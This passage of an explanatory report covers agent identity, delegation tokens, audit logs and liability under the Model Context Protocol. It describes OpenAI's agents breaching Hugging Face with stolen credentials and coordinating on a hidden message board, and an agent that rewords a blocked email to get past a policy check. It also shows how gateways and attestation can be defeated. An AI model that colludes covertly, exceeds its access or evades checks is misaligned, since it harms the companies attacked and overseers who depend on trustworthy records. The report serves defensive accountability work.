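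Under the newer method, the application's identifier is the web address of a short document about it. In Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the authorization server fetches the document and checks that the identifier inside matches the address and that the reply will go to a destination listed there. An impostor can still copy a name and logo but can't publish a document on the real company's domain. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, a draft standard by Parecki and Smith (2025), recommends showing users the domain alongside the name and logo, and suggests extra warnings for new domains or for the first 100 users of an unfamiliar application.

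The method works less well for applications on the user's own computer. These often receive the reply at "localhost", an address that means "this machine", where another program may be able to listen and impersonate the application. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the documents alone cannot prevent this.

In July 2026, the designers took up the problem of identifying which authorization server has replied. After the bookkeeper approves a request, the browser brings the host a one-time code, which the host exchanges for a token. Replies in the original OAuth standard did not identify the authorization server that sent them, so an attacker who ran one of the host's authorization servers could trick the host into handing over a code from an honest one. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) say such mix-ups are more common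 with MCP because one client connects to many servers.

*OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (RFC 9207, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett) defines a way for the authorization server to include its own identifier in its reply. The host records the identifier it expects before sending the user to log in, and rejects the reply if the identifiers differ. MCP currently only recommends that authorization servers include the identifier. A host can accept a reply without one unless the authorization server has announced that it always sends it. MCP's designers expect to require the identifier in a later revision.

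Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes introduce no fundamentally new ideas and mainly apply established practice to agents. That is a reasonable defence of their quality, but it also suggests that the designers could have adopted some of them earlier, since RFC 8707 (2020) and RFC 9207 (2022) both predate MCP.

These rules apply only where authorization is used, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes it optional. It also advises servers that run on the user's own machine to get their credentials in another way. The rules also would not have exposed the plumbing firm's supplier, whose server could have a genuine address, use a proper authorization server and reject tokens meant for others while still copying every invoice.

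### Recording that one party acts for another

If the firm's agent uses a token that identifies only the bookkeeper, the services it calls can't tell the two apart. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) calls this impersonation. It is legitimate if the authorization server allows it, but the record then shows the agent's actions as the bookkeeper's, which makes it easier to blame the bookkeeper unfairly. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that developers who apply unmodified OAuth to agents end up with either impersonation or fixed keys that give too much access.

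The alternative is delegation, in which the token identifies both parties. A program sends the token it holds to the authorization server and asks for a new one to use at the next service. It can also send a second token to identify itself. The server may then issue a token that lists the bookkeeper as the subject and the agent as the current actor, in an entry called the "act" claim. If the agent passes the job to another program, the next token can list that program as the current actor, with the agent nested inside the claim as the previous one.

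Token exchange under RFC 8693 can produce a complete list of the actors' names, but the standard does not guarantee one. The second token, which identifies the acting party, is optional, and the authorization server decides whether to record delegation at all. A service that receives the resulting token must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, because their nested names are "informational only". The new token can also remain valid after the user cancels the original.

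McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that the authorization server issuing the latest token may have copied the earlier names without checking them. The draft gives the example of an employee, Alice, whose agent books a business trip through an outside company. Alice remains the subject throughout, while the actor changes from her agent to the booking company's tool. McGuinness proposes a common format for such tokens, so that each company can tell who is acting and whether that actor is a person, a service or an AI agent. The companies would still have to agree on whether a given agent may act for Alice.

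*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens: one identifies the user, one describes the agent, and one records what the user has allowed that agent to do. The second and third tokens would give an investigator much more information than an "act" claim, which may contain little more than an identifier.

The design would also turn permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and an auditor can read. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that organisations could adopt the design without replacing their existing login systems. The bookkeeper might write, "Send invoices only to customers in our accounts," and the firm's mail provider could then block a copy addressed to a stranger. Somebody would need to check the translation, because a wrong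 rule would look as official as a correct one. The rule would apply only on services that enforce it.

### Following a token through the invoice story

Suppose the firm's host, the email server and the mail provider all follow MCP's current rules. The bookkeeper approves the connection to the email server, and the host receives a token for that server alone. The email server then needs access to the firm's account with the mail provider, which is a different company. MCP forbids the server to forward the host's token, so it uses a separate token that the mail provider's authorization server issued when the bookkeeper connected the account. Suppose the email server also saves a copy of each invoice with a storage company, where the supplier has its own account.

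| Call | What the caller presents | Whom the recipient can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Host to email server | A token for the email server | The bookkeeper and the host |
| Email server to mail provider | A token for the firm's mail account | The firm and the email server |
| Email server to storage company | The supplier's own key | The supplier |

Identification first fails at the second call, where the mail provider has no evidence that an agent was involved. By the third call, the plumbing firm can't be identified either. The storage company can truthfully say that its customer uploaded a file, and nothing in the credentials connects that file to the bookkeeper's request.

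One good reason for the ban on forwarding tokens, given in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, is that a service receiving a forwarded token may record the wrong party as the caller, which makes incidents harder to investigate. The ban ensures that each service can identify its immediate caller, but it doesn't oblige that caller to reveal whom it is acting for. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025), a blog post about the June 2025 rules, complained that they gave tool servers no standard way to prove their identity to further services. The current rules allow a tool server to use OAuth for this, but don't require it to pass on the names of earlier callers.

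Some tool servers use one fixed identity with an outside service for all the applications that connect to them. The service can't tell those applications apart, so it may treat a user's approval of one as approval of another. MCP therefore requires such a server to ask the user to approve each application separately.

Token exchange could preserve the names at the second call if the mail provider's authorization server accepted tokens from the email server's authorization server. This is fairly easy to arrange within one company, but separate companies need an agreement, and there is usually no time to make one when an agent picks its supplier at run time.

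### Proposals for a chain that outsiders can check

Several groups are trying to make the whole chain verifiable. *AI Identity* reported in April 2026 that no widely used token format carried a delegation chain that software could verify cryptographically, and that a US government project on AI identity regarded the lack of a standard format as an obstacle to adoption by companies. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed draft rules for preserving and checking the list of actors. Its six variants differ partly in how much of the list each service can see, since a company may not want to reveal all its suppliers.

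*AIP* (2026) proposes a token to which each delegating party adds a signed block, which can narrow the permissions that party received. In the designers' tests, their software checked a token for a single call in less than a fifth of a millisecond and rejected all 600 attacks they tried. Each further step added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. Speed and size are therefore unlikely to hold such schemes back. Persuading every company in a chain to use the same scheme is harder. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reviews several proposals, including one with a formal argument that a single unverifiable agent undermines the checks on every agent after it.

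Payments are further along, probably because the parties already have contracts and a strong interest in settling disputes. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed mandate records what the user authorised. The mandate includes a hash of the transaction's contents, so nobody can reuse the signature for a different purchase. A similar mandate for email could cover each invoice's recipient and text, and the stranger's copy would then have no mandate.

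Even so, a dishonest supplier could avoid all these schemes at the third call. The storage company has no reason to ask for proof that the plumbing firm approved an upload, because its customer is the supplier. A delegation chain constrains only parties that have to present it, and a supplier that has the invoice can send it to any service that accepts files from unknown senders.

### Names in a registry

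Tokens identify the parties to a call, but somebody first has to decide which tool server to connect. In the official MCP Registry, a server's name begins with either its publisher's domain written backwards ("com.example" for example.com) or "io.github" and the publisher's GitHub account name. A publisher can prove control of a domain by putting a public key in the domain's settings and signing with the matching private key. For servers distributed as packages, the registry also checks that the package contains the registered name, so a stranger can't list somebody else's package as their own.

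Under this system, an impostor could still register a server called "postmark-mcp", but only with a prefix that did not belong to Postmark. The user or the host would have to notice the prefix. A host could display it prominently, or warn users when a server for a well-known product comes from a domain other than the product's own.

The rule covers only the official registry. The impostor Postmark server was on npm, where anyone can claim a plain package name that isn't taken. Even a correct prefix can mislead if the domain or account has a new owner.

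### Signed and pinned tool definitions

A host can also check whether a tool's definition (its name, description and inputs) has changed since the user approved it. To pin a definition, the host hashes it at approval and stores the hash. Whenever the server sends its list of tools again, the host hashes the definition it receives and compares the two hashes. If they differ, the host can block the tool until the user has seen the new version.

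The supplier can also sign the definition with a private key, and the host can check the signature with the supplier's public key. This would reveal whether a marketplace or an intruder had altered the text on the way. It would not reveal a harmful change by the supplier, whose signature on the new text would also be valid. Pinning detects a change no matter who made it, but the user still has to judge whether the new text is harmful.

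The Model Context Protocol doesn't require definitions to be signed or pinned, and *Key Changes*, its list of the July 2026 changes, includes no rule on either. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft recommends a central registry that pins definitions, with a gateway that checks calls before they reach any server. This suits a large company with staff to run the gateway. A small firm would depend on its host to pin definitions, and it is unclear how many hosts do.

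A firm can also pin code if it installs the server on its own machine, but not if the server runs on the supplier's machine. Any user of the impostor Postmark server who had stayed on version 1.0.15 would have avoided the line that copied their email, but would also have missed any later security fixes.

### What a key holder has proved

A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular key, but cryptography doesn't help an investigator identify who used it or decide whether that person is responsible. To attribute the signature to the key's owner, the investigator has to assume that the owner kept the key safe. Assigning responsibility also requires knowing what the signed software did and why.

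In all three versions of the invoice story, the email server would pass the same checks, and the bookkeeper would see the same verified name. A deceitful supplier signs its server with its own key. An intruder who has taken over the supplier's account may be able to sign with that key too. If a careless programmer forgets to remove a test address, the programmer's employer signs that version, believing it to be safe.

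Verified names would still have helped the firm find the supplier after the leak, and the supplier could not easily have denied that the server was its own. The supplier could still have blamed an intruder, and the firm would have needed the supplier's own records to disprove that.

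## Whether the chain can be reconstructed afterwards

If the plumbing firm finds its email supplier and the supplier blames an intruder, somebody has to work out what happened from whatever records survive. Those records are split among the host, the supplier, the mail provider and perhaps a storage company the firm has never heard of. Each company keeps records for its own purposes, usually to find bugs, and each has reasons to prefer one account of the leak over another.

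Better records can help an investigator match entries from different companies. They can also make it harder for a company to alter or invent entries without anyone noticing.

### Ordinary logs

An ordinary log is a file or database in which a program records what it did. The host's log might show that the agent called a "send_email" tool at 9:14, that the recipient was a customer, and that the server returned "Email sent". The people who run the program can usually edit its log without leaving a trace, so an outsider has to trust them that the entries are genuine and complete.

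An honest operator's log can still be too incomplete to reconstruct the chain. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a tutorial for lawyers and others who handle electronic evidence, lists choices that engineers make long before any dispute: whether to record a tool call's inputs and reply or only that the call took place, whether to keep entries for 30 days or 400, and whether to log every request or one in a hundred. Logging one request in a hundred is sensible for measuring a server's speed, but if the firm sends 40 invoices a month, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them appears in the log.

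A log is also weak evidence if the program that misbehaved wrote it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) raises this objection to agents that record their own actions, because hidden instructions or a bug could corrupt the record along with the action. A host can reduce the risk by keeping the log in a separate program that the model can't write to.

### Trace identifiers

Even good logs are hard to compare if nobody can tell which entries belong to the same request. Under W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, the program that starts a request picks a long random number, called the trace identifier, and sends it with the request. Every program that handles the request adds this number, and a shorter one for the current step, to its own log entries and to any further requests it makes. An investigator can then arrange the entries as a tree that shows which step led to which.

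The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies the names that each message uses for these numbers. Its maintainers say a trace can now follow a tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next, and appear as a single tree.

Suppose the host, the email server and the mail provider all use the standard. Tracing software often records outgoing requests automatically, so if a programmer at the supplier forgot to remove a test address, the tree would probably show a second email for each invoice. But a deceitful supplier could send the copy without the identifier, or with a new one, and the tree would still look complete. The standard doesn't verify that a program used the right identifier or reported every step.

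Somebody also has to collect the entries in one place, which is routine within a company. But the supplier's entries normally go to its own tracing system, and the firm sees them only if the supplier shares them, so trace identifiers mainly help companies that already want to cooperate.

### How MCP lost its sessions

The same revision removed sessions, which investigators could have used. Until July, a client using MCP over the web could open a session with a server and receive an identifier to include in every later request. Requests with that identifier went to one machine, or to several that shared a store of session data. Whatever component tracked the session could list the client's requests to that server in order.

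Sessions made large servers awkward to run, so the maintainers dropped them. If the agent now sends five invoices, a different machine may handle each one without needing any record of the other four. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), an article published by the Agentic AI Foundation, concludes that no single component now has a complete record of what happened. Siddique therefore wants evidence to travel with each call, so that nobody has to piece it together later.

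This is true of the server's side, but the host still keeps the full conversation. The host could not see the server's own work before July either. A session also covered only one server, so it never linked the email server's work to the accounting server's. The change mostly affects suppliers and anyone who relies on their records, because a supplier may now have to collect one customer's requests from several machines.

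Besides providing trace identifiers, the revision partly compensates in two other ways. Requests sent over the web must now name the operation and the tool in a header, which a gateway can log without reading the invoice. A server may also ask the user a question only while handling a client's request, so an investigator can trace each question to the request that prompted it. But the maintainers have deprecated MCP's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year. For structured records, they now recommend OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source system for traces and logs.

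### Hash chains and signatures

A hash chain makes it harder to alter a log unnoticed. The program that keeps the log computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ∥ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the hash for the previous entry, H is a hash function and ∥ joins the two end to end. Suppose entry 12 records the bookkeeper's approval of the email server, and somebody later changes the time it gives. The hash for entry 12 no longer matches. If they recompute that hash, the hash for entry 13 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

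An outsider can use the hash chain to check that the log is consistent, but not that it is the original. The company that keeps the log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash in moments. It can also delete the last few entries and leave a valid chain. To rule this out, someone else needs a copy of a recent hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. The company then can't rewrite the anchored entries without creating a mismatch, though the entries may have been false from the start.

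A digital signature lets an outsider confirm whose key signed the log without access to the company's systems, but the outsider still has to trust the signer to have recorded the truth. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that signing a log later cannot show that nobody changed it beforehand. If the supplier signs its log the day after the firm complains, the signature can reveal only changes made after the signing.

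### Receipts from the other side

*Notarized Agents* proposes that the services an agent uses, rather than the agent itself, should sign the records of what it does. The idea comes from lost-item trackers, where strangers' iPhones report a tag's location and the tag's owner controls none of the phones. Each service would sign a receipt for what the agent asked it to do and add the receipt to a log. The agent's owner would collect the receipts, check the signatures against a list of known services, and decrypt the contents, which nobody else could read. A compromised agent could not forge the receipts because it would not have the services' keys.

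This works well when the agent is the suspect and the services are honest. At the plumbing firm, the suspect is the email server, which could sign a receipt for one email and leave out the copy. The mail provider has no reason to hide a second recipient, so its receipt would be much better evidence, but that receipt would exist only if the copy went through the firm's mail account. If the supplier uploaded the invoice to its own storage account instead, any receipt would go to the supplier.

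### Hardware attestation

All of these records depend on the honesty of whoever runs the software that writes them. Some processors can reduce this dependence with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps code and data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter them. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the code running in that area. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's published keys.

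Siddique describes an open-source gateway called cMCP that uses this for tool calls. A call goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the call to the gateway instead of directly to the tool server.
2. Inside the protected area, the gateway compares the call with a written policy and allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
3. The gateway adds the decision to a log inside the protected area.
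4. It issues a signed record of which tools the agent called and how the policy decided each call. By default it issues one record per session, but the operator can configure it to issue one per call.
5. An outsider checks the record against the attestation, which includes a hash of the policy, and so confirms that the approved rules were the ones in force.

The outsider no longer has to trust the firm or the company that runs the gateway, but still has to trust the chip maker, the software built into the processor and whoever judged the policy to be good. Siddique acknowledges that the design assumes an attacker who works remotely or misuses an administrator's account, and that somebody with physical access to the machine can defeat it. An attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. A customer who suspects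 the firm that owns the machine therefore has less protection than one who suspects a remote attacker.

The attestation also covers only what happens up to the gateway. It would show that the firm's agent asked the email server to send an invoice to the right customer and that the policy allowed this, but not what the server did next. The project plans to extend the attestation to tool servers. The firm could then check which version of a supplier's code had handled its invoices, which would help when a supplier publishes one version and runs another. Somebody would still have to read the code that ran and notice the line that copied the invoices.

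cMCP is a developer preview. Its programmers have checked its verification software against genuine evidence from AMD and Intel processors in commercial data centres. Siddique expects the record format to stay open while companies charge for vouching for the records, much as certificate authorities do for websites. But Siddique concedes that this could concentrate power again, and that the format might drift towards the needs of its largest user.

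### The five parts of an audit verdict

Even a perfectly preserved record is of little use if it doesn't contain what an investigator needs. Nian and colleagues try to specify what investigators need. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations, auditability as the property that makes this possible, and auditing as the process of doing it. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

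In their scheme, an audit should end in a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the evidence from alteration. Each part depends on a separate condition.

| Condition | Question it answers | What the plumbing firm's host could offer |
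|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The call to the email server, with its inputs if the log keeps them |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The bookkeeper's approval and any failed attempts |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | An answer for rules about the call, but not for rules about what the server did |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The bookkeeper, the agent and the server, but nobody further along |
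| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Anything from an editable file to a signed hash chain |

Nian and colleagues measure most of these conditions in two ways, coverage and fidelity, because a record can exist and still be useless. Suppose the firm's log lists all 40 of the month's calls to the email tool but records only the tool's name, which is one of four facts an investigator needs about each call. The log then has 100% coverage of actions but only 25% fidelity.

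The same action can look innocent or suspicious depending on what came before it. In one example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and tries again. A person then approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was following the rules or getting around them.

The five-part verdict shows who did what and which rules they broke, but not whether anyone deserves blame. The framework covers only structural rules, which a machine can check, such as a rule that a tool needs prior approval. People have to judge whether the bookkeeper was careless to accept an unknown server. Nian and colleagues also leave each deployer to decide how complete a record must be and offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds.

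### A field that nobody recorded

The most useful part of the paper for disputes about intermediaries is a short proposition. Let π be a structural rule, and let F be the set of fields needed to decide whether somebody broke it. If the records of all the steps that bear on the rule lack the same field in F, the verdict on π is ⊥ (undecidable). The proof takes a few lines. An auditor needs every field in F to decide whether the rule was broken, and at least one is in none of the relevant records.

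Suppose the plumbing firm has a rule that only the customer named on an invoice may receive it. To check this, an auditor needs the customer's name and every address that received the invoice. The relevant steps are the agent's call to the email server and the server's sending of the email. The host recorded the customer and the address the agent asked for, but not the addresses the server used, because the server replied only "Email sent". The auditor therefore cannot tell whether the firm followed the rule, and the verdict is ⊥. Adding more entries of the same kind, or signing each one, would not change the verdict.

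The firm may also require the bookkeeper to approve a server before the agent uses it. To check this, an auditor needs to know who approved which server, when they approved it, and when the agent first called it. The host recorded all of this. The firm can therefore prove whether the bookkeeper followed the rules but not whether the supplier did, which could make the bookkeeper the moral crumple zone.

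A single outside record could resolve this. If the copies went through the firm's mail account, the mail provider's log would show the extra recipient, and the verdict on the first rule would change from undecidable to violated. If the supplier used its own mail system, the firm would have to get the missing field from the supplier or from whoever received the copies.

Nian and colleagues admit that their proposition is "not a deep result". It is also a little too strict for real investigations. If a rule has two requirements and the record shows that somebody broke one, the auditor doesn't need the field for the other. Still, deployers can use the proposition before anything goes wrong, by listing the rules they care about and the fields each rule requires, then checking whether any party records those fields.

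### How practical better records are

Nian and colleagues support their case with results from three tools they developed themselves, which they acknowledge is a limitation. They tested each tool separately and did not fully audit a working system.

Agent Audit scans an agent's code for security flaws before anyone uses it. In six well-known open-source projects it reported 617 findings, of which 269 were critical and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The findings don't measure record-keeping, but the researchers infer that projects with such basic security flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That inference is plausible but indirect. The count is also uncertain, because only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. A later version, which the researchers ran on OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose marketplace attracted hundreds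 of malicious skills, reported 680 findings and automatically classed 615 of them as probable false alarms.

Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a policy, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It adds each decision to a signed hash chain. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds in only about one call in a hundred. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

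This is good evidence that speed is no excuse for poor records, but weaker evidence that records like Aegis's would settle who was responsible. Aegis recorded each action's immediate executor and session, but not the full chain of parties that had passed the request along. At the plumbing firm, it would probably have recorded a correct call, a correct reply and a decision to allow it, all properly signed, but not the stranger's address.

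The third tool, implicit execution tracing, is for cases where the logs are missing. When several agents write a text together, it slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. When the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, the rate of correct attribution to agents was only 21.51% to 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the comparison methods.

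The lower figures are hard to interpret, because a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods' scores suggest that the test was harder than picking one agent from the group, but a result wrong about three times in four would be a poor basis for blaming anyone. The method also works only on text from agents that carried the hidden signal when they wrote it, so it would not help with an email server that copies mail using ordinary code.

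None of the three tools combines records from different companies. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several parties could reach a joint verdict when each has only part of the trace. This is normally the case when agents choose their tools at run time.

### Matching records after the Hugging Face intrusion

The largest public example of such a reconstruction is the investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Ralph Losey, a retired lawyer who specialised in electronic evidence, describes the records in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*. OpenAI's investigation involved more than seven billion logs, and Hugging Face had recorded roughly 15,000 to 17,000 events. Both companies needed AI to go through their records.

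OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the two sides of the attack through stolen credentials. On 19 July, OpenAI detected a breach of its own systems. During the clean-up the next day, it found credentials belonging to Hugging Face and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because somebody had used them to breach its systems. Until then, Losey writes, the companies had seen the breaches as two separate incidents.

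Names in the records were not reliable either. The agents had left messages for one another on a hidden board, and one agent warned that authenticated names "can be posted by anyone". They discussed signing their messages to help them recognise impostors. An investigator who trusted the displayed names might have attributed an action to the wrong agent.

The reconstruction had one limit that better logging would not remove. Kamaria (2026), in *Suggestion Regarding Proposed Rule 707*, a submission to the committee that drafts US evidence rules, argues that investigators can trace what an agent did but cannot reproduce it. A model may choose differently each time it runs, its developer may have replaced it, and the temporary machines it used may no longer exist. This is a problem for Hu and colleagues' causal attribution function, which they suggested approximating by replaying a run with one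 component changed. An investigator would need many replays, with the original model and the same tools, to estimate how much the change affected the chance of harm.

### Agent logs in court

A party that wants to use a log in a US federal court must first authenticate it by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party claims. The threshold is fairly low. A witness who knows the system can testify about it. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence also allows evidence that describes a process and shows that it produces accurate results, and Rule 902(13) allows a written certification in place of live testimony.

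Courts have rarely dealt with the rule on processes. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found only 19 federal opinions that did so between January 2020 and April 2026, and in only two of them had the party offering the evidence relied on the rule. The evidence came from sources such as phones, computers, banking systems and GPS devices. In one case, a court in Mississippi refused to accept data from a delivery truck on certifications alone, because they did not address the accuracy of the system that had collected it. A court could refuse a supplier's agent logs for the same reason if the supplier certifies them without explaining how the logging worked. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery had yet to see a court order that directly tested whether an agent's log was authentic.

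Authenticating a log does not settle what it proves. Kamaria, a consultant who promotes a four-level scale for classifying such evidence, points out that a certification establishes where a record came from but not everything the system did to produce it. A log shows that software captured some data but not that anybody looked at it. The entry for the bookkeeper's approval would prove the click, but not what was on the screen or for how long, unless the host also recorded that.

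ComplexDiscovery's tutorial includes a mock essay arguing that an agent's log is "the first draft of its operator's defense". An imaginary tutor's questions narrow this to a more useful claim, that the log is a designed object, so lawyers should ask for the design as well as the entries. For the plumbing firm, that would mean asking the supplier which events its software records and omits, who can edit the log and when the entries expire. A court can admit a log that counts as a business record even though the company that wrote it has a stake in the case, but Rule 803(6)(E) lets the other side argue that the way the company prepared it makes it untrustworthy.

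The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) thinks the hearsay rule, which restricts the use of statements made out of court, probably doesn't apply to an AI system's output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Its draft Rule 707 would instead require AI output to meet the standards for expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert and it would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. In its commentary on the draft, the committee tells courts to look at which records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

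A record that an agent called a tool at 9:14 is probably not expert opinion, so the draft would not apply to most raw logs. It could well apply to an AI system's account of what billions of log entries mean, which is the kind of help that OpenAI and Hugging Face needed. In May, the committee revised the draft but did not advance it. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium planned for October on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The *Texas Law Review* essay gives December 2029 as the earliest the rule could take effect.

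Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act against a party that lost logs or other electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them once it should have expected a lawsuit. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of the records. The plumbing firm's customer discovered the leak after some weeks. If the supplier normally deletes its logs after 30 days, many of the relevant entries may have been deleted before anybody complained, and the supplier would probably face no penalty.

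The EU's AI Act will require providers to build automatic logging into high-risk systems, and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties, like the Act's other rules for such systems, start on delayed dates in 2027 and 2028. They won't apply to an agent that only sends invoices. An international standard for AI system logs, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft ballot on 28 August 2026.

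### Customers' data in the records

A log detailed enough to prove the leak may contain much of what leaked. If the host keeps the full inputs of every call, its log includes each customer's name and address and a list of the work done in their house. An intruder could steal the log, and any company that receives it as evidence gets another copy of the data. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed audit records can conflict with this principle, and don't establish which privacy protections would leave the records good enough for an audit.

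A company can log a hash of each invoice instead of its text. It can later show that an invoice in its files matches one the agent sent, but someone who steals the log would learn much less. Hashing works badly for email addresses because a thief with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The receipts in *Notarized Agents* instead include the contents, encrypted for the agent's owner.

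Deleting logs after 30 days limits what a thief can take, but a customer who discovers a leak in the sixth week needs the older entries. The firm could keep full details for a month and a shorter record for a year, containing the time, the tool, the server's identity and keyed hashes of the recipients. If the mail provider later produced a list of addresses, the firm could compute their keyed hashes and compare them with the record to see which addresses its agent had never requested.

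If a customer asks the firm to erase their data, deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain at that point. The firm can avoid this by chaining only the hashes of the entries and storing the text separately, so that it can erase an invoice without disturbing the rest. The log still shows that the agent sent something at 9:14, but the firm can no longer use it to prove what the invoice contained.

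## Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply

An investigator with good records might learn that the marketplace skipped a check, the bookkeeper clicked too quickly and the supplier's programmer forgot to remove a test address. Somebody would still have to decide which of them should have prevented the harm. Many lawyers and economists would compare what each precaution would have cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to make the least-cost avoider, the party that could have avoided the accident most cheaply, pay for it. That party then has a reason to take the precaution whenever it costs less than the harm.

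If the supplier built the email server to steal invoices, it was the least-cost avoider, since it could have prevented the harm by not stealing them. If the cause was instead a forgotten test address, a programmer could have removed it in a few minutes. Comparing the costs of prevention is more useful when the supplier has disappeared or an intruder has taken over its account, because a court then has to decide which of the remaining parties could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

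A related test, the Hand formula, helps a court decide whether one party took enough care. Judge Learned Hand stated it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. A party is careless if it skipped a precaution for which

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI and includes the cost of content filters and human oversight in B. It also suggests using an AI system's own risk estimates as evidence of P and L. Those estimates would not help much with the invoices, because nothing in the email server's description would have led the model to predict a theft.

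The two tests can give different answers. Several parties may be negligent under the Hand formula, or none may be, whereas the search for a least-cost avoider is meant to pick one.

### A calculation for the invoices

Suppose a leak costs the firm and its customers $20,000, one in 500 email servers on the marketplace copies mail, and a technician charges $500 to test a server. The expected loss from accepting an unchecked server is $20,000 ÷ 500 = $40. The test costs more than 12 times that, so the firm was not careless to skip it.

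Now suppose 5,000 firms use the same server. The marketplace could pay a reviewer $200 to check the code, but the reviewer would catch only half of the bad servers, while a technician would catch all of them.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| One firm hires a technician | $500 | $40 |
| All 5,000 firms hire technicians | $2,500,000 | $200,000 |
| The marketplace reviews the server once | $200 | $100,000 |

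Even this mediocre review is worth its cost once more than ten firms use the server. Under the Hand formula, the marketplace was careless to skip it, although no single firm was careless to skip its own test. Google's changes to Android's defaults similarly protected many apps at once.

The answer depends heavily on P, the probability that a server is bad. Hiring the technician is worthwhile if P is above 2.5%. Koi found that 12% of ClawHub's skills were bad. At that rate, the expected loss would be $2,400, and a firm that picked a skill there at random would have been careless not to test it.

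The answer also depends on what a check can catch. If the copying code is on the supplier's own machine, the marketplace's review cannot prevent the copying, however many firms use the server.

### How well people judge approval prompts

Asking the user for approval is easy for a host's maker because the user does the checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code, its programming agent, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

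Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But ordinary users don't seem very watchful either. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, although most are probably harmless. They do reject 39% of the plans it shows them.

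People did better in two smaller studies. In one, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Those who first set standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer, because they mostly chose the rule "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about.

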